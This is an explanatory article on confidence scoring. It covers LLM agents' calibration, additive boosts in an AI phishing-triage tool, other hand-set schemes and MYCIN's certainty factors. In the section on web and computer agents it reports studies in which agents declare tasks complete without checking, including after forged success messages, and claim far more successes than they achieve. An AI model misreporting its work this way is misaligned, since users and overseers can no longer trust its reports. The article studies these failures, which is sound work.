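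In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) found a different pattern on SWE-bench Verified, an easier coding test. After every tool call, they asked ten models how likely they were to solve the task. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became substantially less so. The Sonnet models' confidence rose quickly on tasks they eventually solved, but it also rose slowly on tasks they eventually failed. As a result, their forecasts first got better at separating solved tasks from failed ones, then became worse at it than they had been at the start.

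Who makes the forecast may explain the conflict. Barkan and colleagues asked the agent doing the work, while Kaddour and colleagues asked a separate copy prompted to look for signs of confusion. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, a 2026 paper that also found agents overconfident, suggests that an agent committed to an action tends to justify it rather than criticise it. But the two coding studies also used different models and tasks, so this explanation is a guess.

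### Claims of success on the web and on computers

When agents do web research, their stated confidence is far too high, but it still helps predict which answers are right. *BrowseConf* (2025) tested agents on BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find online. When the best model stated 90% to 94% confidence, 53% of its answers were right. But accuracy was close to zero for answers below 70% confidence and more than double the overall average for those above 95%.

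Many agents that operate a browser or a desktop give no confidence score and just declare the task complete. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) describes tests on websites that researchers had deliberately altered. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a product return, received a forged success message and declared the task finished without checking the order's status. Four of the six agents that worked from a page's text declared completion in 99% to 100% of the altered runs, and 54% to 85% of those runs had failed. In *StressWeb* (2026), agents on altered sites also claimed up to 5.3 times as many successes as they achieved.

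An agent's claim of success can be uninformative even when a test isn't designed to fool it. *CURA* (2026) gives results for two agents on 361 computer tasks. The stronger one, qwen3.7-plus, completed 290 tasks, or 80.3%. It claimed success on 331 tasks and was right about 80.7% of those. It claimed success in 92% of the runs that succeeded and 90% of the runs that failed, so the likelihood ratio is only about 1.02. A confidence boost for "the agent reports success" would have had almost no evidence behind it. The weaker agent was right in only 44.9% of its claims, but it admitted failure 142 times, and its claims had a likelihood ratio of about 1.8. The stronger agent's claims were therefore less informative, even though a developer looking only at the share of correct claims would probably give them the larger boost.

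Past experience can be a better guide to whether an agent succeeded than the agent's own stated confidence. On AppWorld, where agents operate simulated apps and failed runs often show no obvious errors, confidence stated after the run had an average AUROC of 0.72. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) reports 0.86 for a method that uses records of earlier tasks instead.

### Counting a tool result twice

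Suppose a model would assign a claim a probability of 0.60 before a search, which is odds of 1.5. The search finds a match with a likelihood ratio of 4, which raises the odds to 6 and the probability to 0.86. If the model has read the search result and updated correctly, its stated probability is already 0.86. A program that then adds 0.10 "because the search found support" raises it to 0.96, which is odds of 24. This has the same effect as multiplying the odds by 4 a second time, and it pushes the score over a 0.90 threshold that the evidence doesn't justify crossing.

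Whether the program counts evidence twice depends on when it asks the model for its confidence. In the invoice example, if the model had already seen the ledger match when it stated 0.70, the program counts the match twice by adding 0.15. If the model stated 0.70 before the search, the program counts the match once, though 0.15 may still be the wrong amount.

The best evidence that models do take search results into account comes from *DualStake* (Xu, Liang and colleagues, 2026), in which a 7-billion-parameter search agent stated its confidence after each search and again after its final answer. To see where the final number came from, the researchers took runs with wrong answers and replaced the model's internal state at the last after-search confidence with the average state from runs with right answers. This raised the expected digit of the final confidence by up to 0.36, while the same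 replacement at the end of the answer raised it by at most 0.07. The final number therefore depends heavily on a judgement the model made just after searching, so a program that averages the two numbers is partly counting the same judgement twice.

The table from Xuan and colleagues is also evidence against boosting confidence after a search, since access to search raised confidence even in wrong answers. If anything, that is a reason to lower it. The case against a boost is weaker for code, because confidence in wrong answers fell when the model could run programs, and a developer might argue that a successful run justifies some increase.

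None of these experiments tests what happens when a program boosts a confidence that already reflects the tool result. Xuan and colleagues compared models with and without tools, rather than the same run before and after a successful call. Barkan and colleagues asked models for their confidence after every call, but they report averages over all calls, successful or not. If a model has already updated on a result, a boost counts that result twice, but it is uncertain how much this inflates confidence in real pipelines.

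A developer could use ordinary logs to measure how much a ledger match should raise confidence. Among answers to which the model gave 0.85 after seeing the ledger search, the developer would compare how often the model was right with a match and without one. If the two rates are equal, the match adds no information beyond the stated confidence, and the right boost is zero.

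## Adding fixed boosts and penalties to a confidence score

A developer who has no such logs has to choose the amounts by judgement. Triage Warden's *Confidence Scoring* documents one set of choices. Triage Warden is an open-source program that investigates security alerts, such as reports of suspicious emails, with the help of Anthropic's Claude models. Its scoring scheme starts at 0.5, adds an amount for each finding, adds more for the number of findings, and subtracts up to 0.3 if data are missing. The worked example is a phishing email, a message that poses as a trustworthy sender to steal passwords or money:

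| Item | Amount | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Starting confidence | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| SPF check failed | +0.15 | 0.65 |
| DKIM check failed | +0.15 | 0.80 |
| Sender's domain less than seven days old | +0.20 | 1.00 |
| Link matches a phishing pattern | +0.25 | 1.25 |
| VirusTotal flags the link | +0.20 | 1.45 |
| Bonus for having five findings | +0.20 | 1.65 |

SPF and DKIM test whether an email comes from the domain it names. SPF checks the sending server against a list that the domain's owner publishes, and DKIM verifies a digital signature. VirusTotal scans links and files with many security products at once.

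The documentation gives the total as 1.0 and reports a confidence of 0.99. The amounts add up to 1.65, which can't be a probability, and the cap hides this. The amounts also differ from those in the general table on the same page, where a suspicious pattern adds 0.1 rather than 0.25.

The total reaches 1.00 before the program checks the link. A company that registered its domain this week and misconfigured its mail server could fail both sender checks while sending a legitimate invoice. The bonus of 0.1 for two or three findings would raise its score to 1.10. Even without the new domain, two failed checks and the bonus come to exactly 0.90.

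That matters because a sample policy on the page lets the program quarantine an email without approval if the verdict is "malicious" and the confidence is at least 0.9. By default, Triage Warden asks an analyst to approve a quarantine. An administrator can release a quarantined email, so the honest company's invoice would probably still arrive, but late, provided that someone notices it is missing.

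### Whether code or the model does the sum

The documentation suggests that no code performs this addition. In the workflow shown in Triage Warden's *Triage Agent*, the program runs its tools, puts the results into a prompt and sends it to Claude. The prompt includes the question "How certain are you (0.0 to 1.0)?" and the program reads the verdict from the reply. The workflow has no step that adds boosts, and the published prompt doesn't include the table of amounts.

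The example verdict in Triage Warden's *AI Triage* also suggests that the reported score is Claude's own stated confidence, and that the table describes how Claude is supposed to arrive at it. The verdict gives a confidence of 0.92 for an email with a two-day-old domain, failed SPF and DKIM checks and a link to a fake Microsoft login page. Adding the amounts from the worked example would have reached the cap of 0.99. However, the published workflow is only an outline, and the running program may do more.

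If a developer added the table's amounts to the number Claude states after reading the tool results, every finding would count twice. The documentation also says that about 90% of verdicts with a confidence of 0.9 are correct. It gives no data for this claim, but it names a metric that users can track to check it.

### What a fixed addition is worth as evidence

Suppose that code does add the amounts. Raising a probability from *p* to *p* + *b* has the same effect as evidence with this likelihood ratio:

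likelihood ratio = [(*p* + *b*) ÷ (1 − *p* − *b*)] ÷ [*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)]

The table applies this to the 0.2 boost for a new domain. The last column gives the correct confidence if the evidence is always as strong as a boost from 0.5 to 0.7 implies.

| Score before | Score after adding 0.2 | Implied likelihood ratio | Score after evidence with a ratio of 2.33 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.30 | 3.9 | 0.21 |
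| 0.50 | 0.70 | 2.3 | 0.70 |
| 0.75 | 0.95 | 6.3 | 0.88 |
| 0.79 | 0.99 | 26 | 0.90 |
| 0.80 | 1.00 | infinite | 0.90 |
| 0.90 | 1.10 | none | 0.95 |

If an email's phishing score is 0.5, adding 0.2 because it comes from a new domain is right if new domains are 2.3 times as common among phishing emails as among honest ones. At 0.75, they would have to be 6.3 times as common. At 0.8, no honest email could come from a new domain. But how often phishers use new domains doesn't depend on the program's current score.

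The strength of a finding therefore depends on when the program adds it. In the worked example, the new domain raises the score from 0.80 to 1.00, which amounts to proof. If the program had checked the domain first, the same finding would have raised it from 0.50 to 0.70. The total is the same either way, but the 0.20 boost doesn't correspond to any particular strength of evidence.

Penalties have the same problem. Subtracting 0.2 from a score of 0.70 divides the odds by 2.3, subtracting it from 0.95 divides them by 6.3, and subtracting it from 0.20 rules the claim out.

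Addition works tolerably well in the middle of the scale. For any starting score between 0.2 and 0.6, adding 0.2 implies a likelihood ratio between 2.25 and 2.67, which is little enough variation when the size of the boost is a guess. But pipelines put their thresholds near the top of the scale, where the implied ratio grows without limit.

### Priors, related findings, counts and missing data

Changing the scale would not fix everything, because the scheme has other faults too.

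The program has no prior for the case at hand. It starts every email at 0.5, which assumes that half of all emails are malicious. Suppose the boosts for the two failed checks and the new domain are each exactly right when applied alone to a score of 0.5, and the findings are independent. Their likelihood ratios are then 1.86, 1.86 and 2.33, which multiply to about 8. If half the emails that reach the program are phishing, an email with all three findings has a 0.89 probability of being phishing. If only 5% are, the probability is 0.30. The documented sum gives 0.99 in both cases. Phishing is presumably much more common among emails that employees have reported as suspicious than among all incoming mail, so one starting value can't suit both.

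The tables also have no entry for reassuring evidence, so they can't produce the 0.92 that the documentation shows for a "benign" verdict. If phishing emails fail a check more often than legitimate ones, they must also pass it less often, so a pass is some evidence that an email is legitimate. PhishGuard's developer, who built another phishing detector, argues in a post on the programming site DEV Community that passes should not lower the risk score because properly authenticated servers can also send malicious messages. That is a good reason to keep the reduction small, but a pass should still lower the score.

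The scheme also treats related findings as independent. Multiplying likelihood ratios is valid only if the findings are conditionally independent, meaning that among phishing emails, and likewise among honest ones, the presence of one finding doesn't change the probability of the other. Suppose 30% of phishing emails and 10% of honest ones fail SPF, and the same percentages fail DKIM. Each failure has a likelihood ratio of 3, so a developer might multiply them to get 9. But if 80% of emails that fail SPF also fail DKIM, whether they are phishing or not, the second failure adds no evidence and the combined ratio is still 3.

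For example, the honest new company's failed checks and new domain have the same cause, which is that the company has only just started. In the worked example, the two findings about the link also overlap, because a link that matches a known phishing pattern is more likely to be on VirusTotal's lists.

Legitimate mail can fail a sender check for other reasons too. An earlier PhishGuard test on DEV Community included a legitimate forwarded message that failed SPF, which raised its risk score only from 0.31 to 0.36. That increase corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 1.2, whereas adding 0.15 to a score of 0.5 implies a ratio of 1.9. A made-up phishing message that failed three sender checks rose from 0.65 to 0.82. These scores are one detector's outputs, not measured frequencies, but they show that a failed check may be weak evidence on its own.

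The scheme also adds a bonus for the number of findings, even though each finding has already added to the score. This bonus depends on how finely the developer divides the evidence. A third sender check, DMARC, can pass only if SPF or DKIM passes, so an email that fails both is certain to fail DMARC. Listing DMARC separately would add another boost for a failed check and increase the number of findings from three to four, raising the bonus from 0.1 to 0.2, even though DMARC's failure would add no new information about the email. A bonus could be right if honest emails often had one of these findings but almost never several together. However, shared causes such as a bad mail setup make it more likely that an honest email with one finding will have others.

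Finally, the penalty for missing data acts as evidence against the claim. If several tools fail and the others find nothing, the score falls from 0.5 to 0.2. If the score is the probability that the email is malicious, the outage has cut the odds to a quarter. A failed lookup is normally not evidence about the email, so the score should depend only on the remaining evidence, which usually leaves it closer to the prior than a full investigation would. Sometimes the score should therefore rise. For example, if reassuring results have lowered the probability from a prior of 0.20 to 0.05 and one of them turns out to be unusable, the score should move back up towards 0.20, but a penalty would lower it further.

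Missing data can also be evidence. An attacker may encrypt an attachment so that scanners can't read it. A failed attachment analysis then makes phishing more likely, but the table subtracts 0.2 for it.

The penalty makes more sense if "confidence" means how much information a verdict is based on. In *Learning with Confidence*, Richardson (2025) distinguishes trust in incoming information from the probability of a claim and warns that people easily confuse the two. Triage Warden uses its score in both ways. Boosts raise the score as evidence of malice accumulates, yet one suggested response to a confidence below 0.6 is to quarantine the email as a precaution. With that option and the sample policy both enabled, the program would quarantine emails with high scores and emails with low scores.

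Leaving a missing result out of the calculation avoids this confusion. PhishGuard records missing or malformed sender checks as "unknown". One of Triage Warden's sample procedures instead replaces a failed reputation lookup with a score of 0.5 and marks the risk as unknown, although 0.5 is medium risk on the documentation's reputation scale.

### Other documented schemes

Layerup's *Confidence engine* describes an agent that reviews insurance applications. Its confidence score starts at 100 and loses points for problems such as unreadable scans, missing pages or two documents that give different incomes. Under the suggested settings, the agent can issue a recommendation without mandatory review if the score is at least 90, and must pass the case to a senior underwriter if the score is below 75. Penalising missing documents does less harm here than in Triage Warden, because a low score only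 leads to human review. But starting at 100 means treating a case as certain until the software notices a problem, so an error it can't detect doesn't lower the score.

When problems are related, Layerup's engine subtracts more than the sum of their separate penalties. Its example is a poor scan of an applicant's main income document combined with a conflict between two stated incomes. If the bad scan caused the apparent conflict, the engine counts one problem twice and then adds an extra penalty. However, there is a case for the extra penalty, because a conflict is harder to settle when one of the documents is barely readable. Whether the penalty is right depends on how often such cases go wrong.

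In *Building Trust in LLM-Generated Code Reviews* (Chhabra, 2026), the model marks each item on a checklist as "pass", "fail" or "uncertain", and ordinary code assigns the scores, so the model is never asked how sure it is. A pass scores 1.0, as does a failure with quoted code as evidence. A failure without evidence scores 0.6 and an uncertain item 0.4. The code then averages the scores, and Chhabra suggests blocking a software release if the average is too low. A pass needs no evidence, so a careless reviewer that passes all 20 items scores 1.0, while a careful one that passes 16 and marks four as uncertain scores 0.88. The average measures how decisive and well documented a review is, which isn't the same as how likely it is to be right.

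gstack's *Confidence calibration resolver*, part of a collection of instructions for coding agents, uses the score mainly to decide which findings to report. Agents score each suspected bug from 1 to 10, and the main report leaves out anything below 5. A finding without quoted code gets a 4 or 5, which is meant to exclude it, though a 5 still appears with a caveat. Requiring evidence is sensible, particularly against false claims that a field doesn't exist in the code. A separate rule would be clearer, because a 4 can mean either that a bug is unlikely or that the agent forgot to quote the code. gstack also adds a point if two reviewers report the same bug.

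Tessl's *Continuous Learning v2* applies similar scoring to habits that a coding agent picks up from its user. Scores run from 0.3 to 0.9, and the agent applies a habit automatically at 0.7 or above. The score rises when a pattern recurs or when the user doesn't correct the agent, so a bad habit can gain confidence because the user hasn't noticed it. Triage Warden's penalty for missing data is a similar mistake in the opposite direction.

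These examples come from developers who chose to publish their rules. They don't show how common hand-set adjustments are or whether the running programs follow their documentation.

### The case for hand-set amounts

With fixed boosts and penalties, an analyst who disagrees with a score can see which finding raised it and by how much, and can argue about that finding. A bare 0.92 from a model doesn't allow this. Layerup emphasizes this advantage and records every penalty with the document and page that caused it, so an auditor can later see why a score changed. But its printed example covers only two of the five areas that make up the total of 72, so readers can't recompute the total from it.

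A table of points in log odds, however, is just as easy to read as one that adds probabilities. On that scale, a failed check might add 0.9 bits and a new domain 1.2 bits. The amounts would still be guesses, but each would multiply the odds by the same factor at a score of 0.8 as at 0.5.

Hand-set amounts also need no labelled data, meaning past cases with known outcomes. A new product has none, but a developer who knows that failed sender checks are suspicious can reasonably use that knowledge before anyone has measured how suspicious they are. This advantage shrinks once the program is in use and analysts' decisions begin to supply labels. Red Canary, a security company, trains a model on emails that its analysts have judged and gives the resulting weights to its phishing agent. These labels can still mislead. Mendral's *How we know if our agent is right* notes that a team may reject the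 agent's proposed code change over style or lack of time, even when the diagnosis was correct.

It also matters which cases a team labels. Triage Warden's documentation recommends logging false positives and reviewing a sample of low-confidence verdicts. But repeated boosts cause most of their harm at high scores, where an email may be quarantined without human review, so a team testing the scheme would also have to sample verdicts above 0.9.

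Even badly chosen amounts may put cases in a useful order. If one email has all the suspicious findings of another plus one more, any positive boost for the extra finding ranks it higher. The amounts affect the order only when each email has a finding the other lacks, such as a new domain in one and a failed signature in the other. This order may be good enough for an analyst deciding what to read first, and rescaling the scores later can improve their calibration without changing the order.

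Triage Warden's cap removes part of this advantage. The raw totals correctly rank the phishing email, at 1.65, above the honest new company, at 1.10, but both would appear as 0.99. A program could sort its queue by the uncapped total without calling it a probability. Mendral tells readers that its agent's confidence is not a calibrated probability, and it requires a diagnosis to meet five criteria for evidence before the agent may give a score.

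## How MYCIN combined uncertain evidence with certainty factors

MYCIN advised doctors on meningitis and infections of the blood. Doctors answered its questions about the patient and the laboratory cultures, and it worked out which organisms were likely and recommended drugs. Its developers had no labelled cases to measure evidence with either, so they too relied on amounts that experts chose by judgement, but they didn't simply add them up.

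### Rules without probabilities

The project's first medical experts, Cohen and Axline, weren't used to analysing their own reasoning. *The Evolution of MYCIN's Rule Form*, a chapter in the team's 1984 book about the project, reports that asking them for everything they knew was useless. Discussing difficult patients worked better, because the experts then justified one decision at a time and the team could write each justification as an if-then rule. The experts could read and criticise these rules one by one.

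The rules in DENDRAL, an earlier program that worked out the structure of chemical compounds, led to definite conclusions. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, another chapter of the same book, reports that Cohen and Axline instead used words such as "suggests" or "lends credence to". MYCIN therefore had to try every rule about a hypothesis and accumulate the evidence for and against it, rather than stop at the first rule that applied.

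Bayes' rule was the standard tool for combining uncertain evidence, but it needs priors and likelihood ratios, and the team had no records from which to estimate most of them. The shortage is worse when findings depend on each other, because ten yes-or-no findings can occur in 1,024 combinations. Heckerman explains in *The Certainty-Factor Model* that other diagnostic programs of the time avoided this problem by assuming that exactly one diagnosis was correct and that the findings were conditionally independent given that diagnosis. Both assumptions were often wrong.

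The team also came to doubt that the experts' numbers were probabilities. One rule concerned bacteria that are round, grow in chains and turn violet in a laboratory test called the Gram stain. In their 1975 paper, *A Model of Inexact Reasoning in Medicine*, Shortliffe and Buchanan describe an expert who put his belief that such an organism was a streptococcus at 0.7. He might accept 0.7 as a probability, but he did not accept that the same findings gave a probability of 0.3 that it was something else. He saw the findings as evidence for streptococcus and not as evidence against it.

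The expert was right about the evidence, but his objection doesn't count against probability theory. Suppose 10% of organisms in such cultures are streptococci and the findings raise the probability to 0.7. The probability that the organism is something else then falls from 0.9 to 0.3, so the evidence counts against that possibility. The expert was describing a change in belief, and the confusion arose because someone read his number as the resulting probability.

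Buchanan and two members of Shortliffe's thesis committee, Patrick Suppes and Byron Brown, urged Shortliffe to formalise the numbers instead of combining them "in a purely ad hoc fashion". Suppes also pressed the team to decide whether it was modelling how physicians think or how they ought to think. The team said it was doing neither. It wanted a program that reached decisions as good as an expert's and that physicians could follow.

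### Belief, disbelief and the certainty factor

Shortliffe and Buchanan defined two measures, one for evidence that raises the probability of a hypothesis and one for evidence that lowers it. With *P*(*h*) as the prior and *P*(*h*|*e*) as the posterior after evidence *e*, they are:

measure of belief, MB = [*P*(*h*|*e*) − *P*(*h*)] ÷ [1 − *P*(*h*)] if the evidence raises the probability, otherwise 0

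measure of disbelief, MD = [*P*(*h*) − *P*(*h*|*e*)] ÷ *P*(*h*) if the evidence lowers it, otherwise 0

certainty factor, CF = MB − MD

The measure of belief (MB) is the share of the remaining doubt about a hypothesis that the evidence removes, and the measure of disbelief (MD) is the share of the existing belief that it removes. A certainty factor (CF) of 1 means the evidence proves the hypothesis, −1 means it disproves the hypothesis, and 0 means it changes nothing.

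| Prior | Posterior | MB | MD | CF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.70 |
| 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.80 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.50 | −0.50 |

This definition accommodates the expert's objection. Evidence that removes a share of the doubt about a hypothesis removes the same share of belief in the opposite hypothesis, so the two certainty factors have the same size and opposite signs. Evidence with a CF of 0.7 for streptococcus has a CF of −0.7, not 0.3, for "not streptococcus".

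People easily mistake a certainty factor (CF) for a probability because the CF nearly equals the posterior when the prior is very small, as the first row of the table shows. MYCIN's design also encouraged the confusion. Shortliffe explains in *Details of the Consultation System* that the program attached one CF to each rule, to represent the strength of the inference, and another to each stored fact, to represent how strongly the evidence so far supported that fact.

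Experts chose most rules' certainty factors directly instead of calculating them from prior and posterior probabilities, because the team had invented the factors for cases where those probabilities were missing. MYCIN printed a phrase beside each number: "weakly suggestive" for 0.3, "suggestive" for 0.7, "strongly suggestive" for 0.8 and "definite" for 1. Apart from the definite rules, the values clustered around 0.8 and 0.2, much as language models favour a few round percentages. Few were negative, which the team attributed to a natural tendency to state evidence in a positive way.

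A few certainty factors came from published statistics, such as those linking a patient's age to the likely cause of meningitis. Most combined the strength of the evidence with how serious a mistake would be. For example, *Pseudomonas* is a bacterium that often kills and resists most common antibiotics, so MYCIN's rules gave it extra weight to make sure the program considered it when choosing drugs. The extra weight could make medical sense and still make the factor useless as a measure of how likely *Pseudomonas* was. The threshold rule of DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju avoids this problem by accounting for the seriousness of a mistake in the threshold instead of the probability.

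A low factor was also ambiguous. A rule with a CF of 0.2 might mean that the expert knew the evidence was weak, or that the expert was only 20% sure the association existed, and MYCIN had no way to record which. *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* later showed that the formal definition of the factors was inconsistent with the formulas MYCIN used to combine them, so the definition indicates what the team intended rather than what the program did.

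### The arithmetic of combination

MYCIN needed a formula for each way in which evidence could meet. When two rules support the same conclusion with factors *X* and *Y*, the combined factor is:

*X* + *Y* − *XY*

The second certainty factor reduces the doubt left by the first in proportion to its own value. For example, a factor of 0.5 leaves half the doubt, and a factor of 0.9 then removes 90% of that, giving a combined factor of 0.95. The order doesn't matter, and the result can't exceed 1.

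Triage Warden's boosts, by contrast, can push a score past 1. If the boosts for the five findings in its phishing example are combined as certainty factors, the result is 0.65, and no cap is needed. Combining factors of 0.80 and 0.20 gives 0.84, while adding them gives 1.00.

If a rule requires several conditions, MYCIN takes the lowest of their certainty factors. If any one of several conditions is enough, it takes the highest. It then multiplies the result by the rule's own factor to get the factor for the conclusion. In one of Shortliffe's examples, a rule with a factor of 0.8 assigns an organism to the family Enterobacteriaceae if it is gram-negative, rod-shaped and aerobic. These three conditions have factors of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.6. The lowest is 0.6, so the conclusion gets 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48.

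Taking the minimum means only the weakest condition counts. If ten conditions each have a factor of 0.9, the minimum is 0.9, but the product is 0.35. Xiong and colleagues used the product to combine the confidence for each step of a model's reasoning.

A short exercise in Lacher's *Stanford CF Algebra* uses all the formulas together. One rule concludes *x* from "*a* and *b*" with a factor of 0.5, and another concludes *x* from "*c* or *d*" with a factor of 0.7. The facts *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* have factors of 1.0, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.7. The first rule contributes 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 and the second contributes 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. Together they give 0.40 + 0.63 − 0.40 × 0.63 = 0.778.

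Heckerman's example is easier to picture. Mr. Holmes gets a call from his neighbour Dr. Watson, who says he can hear a burglar alarm from the direction of Holmes's house. Watson is a practical joker, so a rule from his call to "the alarm is sounding" has a factor of only 0.5. Another neighbour, Mrs. Gibbons, is more reliable despite occasional drinking problems, and her call has a factor of 0.9. A third rule leads from the alarm to a burglary with a factor of 0.99. If both neighbours report the alarm, the steps are:

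- Alarm: 0.5 + 0.9 − 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.95
- Burglary: 0.99 × 0.95 = 0.94

The 0.94 measures how much the calls should strengthen Holmes's belief in a burglary, not the probability that one has taken place, which also depends on how common burglaries are in his street.

How a developer divides up the rules can change the answer. Suppose any of three findings supports a diagnosis with a factor of 0.5, and a patient certainly has all three. A single rule with "or" between the findings takes the highest value and gives 0.5, while three separate rules combine to give 0.875. MYCIN didn't allow a rule whose main connective was "or", and the team encouraged rule writers to split such rules. Splitting them would have made no difference if the rules had been certain. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* admits that the combined result might be very different from the number an expert would have given for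 the single rule. The team left the program as it was because no clear need for a change arose.

### Van Melle's repair for conflicting evidence

The original version of MYCIN combined all the supporting factors into one MB and all the opposing factors into one MD, then subtracted MD from MB. This let one strong opposing rule cancel any number of supporting ones, which the team found occasionally led to wrong inferences. For example, eight or nine supporting rules with factors between 0.4 and 0.8 bring MB to about 0.999. A single opposing rule with a factor of 0.8 then reduces the result to 0.999 − 0.8 = 0.199, just under the 0.2 cutoff for treating a conclusion as known.

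Bill van Melle, a member of the team, replaced the subtraction with a new formula for two factors of opposite sign:

(*X* + *Y*) ÷ (1 − the smaller of |*X*| and |*Y*|)

Now 0.999 and −0.8 give 0.199 ÷ 0.2, or about 0.995. The opposing rule still widens the gap between the factor and 1 from 0.001 to 0.005, but it no longer cancels most of the support. When the two sides are nearly equal, the result stays close to zero. For example, 0.55 and −0.5 give 0.1, compared with 0.05 under the old rule.

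The new formula also saved memory and computing time. Under the old method, MYCIN had to store MB and MD separately for every hypothesis, because subtracting as it went would have made the answer depend on the order of the rules. For example, with factors of 0.5, 0.5 and −0.5, combining the two positive factors first gives 0.75, and including the negative one then gives 0.25. Combining one positive factor with the negative one first gives 0, and including the other positive factor then gives 0.5. Van Melle's formula gives 0.5 in either order, so the program could keep one running number for each hypothesis. *Certainty Factor Combination* points out this advantage, and also that a factor of 1 or −1 overrides everything else. But if one rule proves a hypothesis and another disproves it, the formula divides zero by zero.

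From about 1977, the revised formula was part of every system built with EMYCIN, a general-purpose version of MYCIN that developers could fill with rules for other subjects. *A Conceptual Model for Inexact Reasoning* notes that many similar products also used the formula.

Whether 0.995 is a better answer than 0.199 depends on where the support comes from. If the eight or nine rules rely on separate findings, one contrary finding should hardly matter. If they all rely on the same laboratory result, the real support is perhaps 0.8, and an opposing factor of 0.8 should cancel it completely. Van Melle's formula gives 0.995 in both cases, and it makes overcounted support harder to overturn.

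### Many weak rules

Overcounting is a particular danger because the combined factor approaches 1 quickly as supporting rules are added. If *n* rules each support a hypothesis with factor *x*, the combined factor is 1 − (1 − *x*)ⁿ.

| Number of rules | Each 0.1 | Each 0.2 | Each 0.3 | Each 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.51 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.41 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.97 |
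| 10 | 0.65 | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.999 |
| 20 | 0.88 | 0.99 | 0.999 | >0.999 |

Ten rules that an expert would each call very weak combine to give 0.65, close to the 0.7 that MYCIN described as "suggestive". Separate pieces of weak evidence can legitimately add up to a strong case, but the rise is wrong when the rules overlap, and no formula that receives only the factors can detect the overlap. Mitch Model, who was investigating certainty factors for another expert system, was the first to point out the problem to the team. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* says that damping factors to slow the rise "could be devised (but were not)", because the problem never became serious in infectious diseases.

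Some members of the team had worried about it in 1976, when Victor Yu, a physician, was writing the rules for meningitis. Yu used factors of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15 because he expected many small clinical signs to add up, as they do when a doctor decides to treat for an organism before the laboratory results arrive. He set up a consistent scale for these values, and if the program gave a result he disliked, he looked for missing medical information rather than changing the factors.

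Bill Clancey, then a student on the project, objected in a series of e-mails that nobody had a clear sense of how 0.05 differed from 0.10. He also suspected that Yu's small rules worked only as a group and should have been a single larger rule. As an example, he made up three rules about rain: a forecast with a 20% chance of rain has a factor of 0.1, a cloudy sky has 0.1, and summer has −0.9. On a cloudy summer day with that forecast, the original method gives −0.71. Clancey's own belief in rain would have been 0.5, because clouds and such a forecast are much stronger evidence of rain in summer, when he expected neither. Van Melle's formula would have given a slightly worse answer, −0.88. Clancey's remedy was a separate rule for the combination, but covering every combination this way would take a great many rules.

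Jan Aikins, another member of the team, doubted that medicine was exact enough for such fine distinctions. She also feared that precise factors would invite disagreement from doctors elsewhere. Yu replied that disagreement was an advantage, because the program's advice affected people's lives and a doctor with contrary data should be able to challenge a specific number. His scale also gave later rule writers fixed reference points.

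Shortliffe had already outlined five alternative models in an internal memo in January 1976. He argued for carefully considering one that would have added prior probabilities to the factors on the rules. The team never built it, partly for lack of time but mainly because MYCIN's decisions were so good without it. Some members also preferred to ask experts for one number per rule, even though a sounder method would have required two or more. Shortliffe later came to favour belief networks, which use probabilities to represent how facts depend on each other. In *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*, he and Heckerman concluded that these networks overcome many of the limitations of certainty factors.

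## What certainty factors assume when read as probabilities

Shortliffe and Buchanan offered certainty factors as an alternative to probability theory but defined them in terms of prior and posterior probabilities. This let J. Barclay Adams of Massachusetts General Hospital check in 1976 whether MYCIN's formulas agreed with the definition. *Probabilistic Reasoning and Certainty Factors*, a shortened version of his paper, shows that much of the model follows from ordinary probability theory if pieces of evidence are independent, but that this condition is much harder to meet than it looks.

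### Adams's two examples

Adams worked with counts of patients. Suppose half of all patients have a disease, and a finding occurs in 60% of those who have it and 20% of those who don't, or 40% of all patients. The finding is then half as common among patients without the disease as among all patients. The measure of belief (MB) is one minus that ratio, or 0.5. MYCIN's definition gives the same figure, because the finding raises the probability of the disease from 0.5 to 0.75, which halves the probability that the patient doesn't have it.

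If a second finding is independent of the first, the ratios multiply:

1 − MB = (1 − MB₁) × (1 − MB₂)

Rearranged, this is MB₁ + MB₂ − MB₁MB₂, which is MYCIN's formula for two supporting rules. Shortliffe and Buchanan had reached it by intuition.

The derivation requires the findings to be independent both among patients without the disease and among all patients. But two findings that point to the same disease tend to occur in the same patients, so they are rarely independent among all patients.

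Adams's first example starts with a disease that one patient in 11 has and a finding with an MB of 0.7. The finding raises the probability eightfold, from 1/11 to 8/11. If a second finding is independent of the first, both among all patients and among those with the disease, the two increases multiply. Because the result can't exceed 1, the second finding can raise the probability by a factor of at most 11/8, which limits its MB to 0.0375 (Adams prints 0.035). An expert who gave both findings an MB of 0.7 would imply a probability of 64/11, or almost 6, but MYCIN would have combined them into a plausible-looking 0.91.

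If one finding proves the disease, the limit on any other independent finding is zero. Shortliffe and Buchanan never mentioned these limits, so an expert had no reason to stay within them.

Adams's other example shows that ranking hypotheses by certainty factor (CF) can put a less probable hypothesis first. MYCIN used CFs to decide which hypotheses deserved further action, but a CF measures a gain in belief. Evidence that raises the probability of one hypothesis from 0.8 to 0.9 has a CF of 0.5. If the same evidence raises another from 0.2 to 0.8, its CF for that hypothesis is 0.75, so the less probable hypothesis ranks higher. This can't happen if all the priors are equal.

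*Uncertainty and Evidential Support* argues that such problems had little effect on MYCIN. MYCIN's main task was to identify organisms, and when there are many candidates, each has a small prior. MYCIN also kept a group of leading candidates rather than naming one best diagnosis. The team conceded that MYCIN used the same model for yes-or-no questions, where one answer must have a prior of at least 0.5.

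### Heckerman's likelihood ratios

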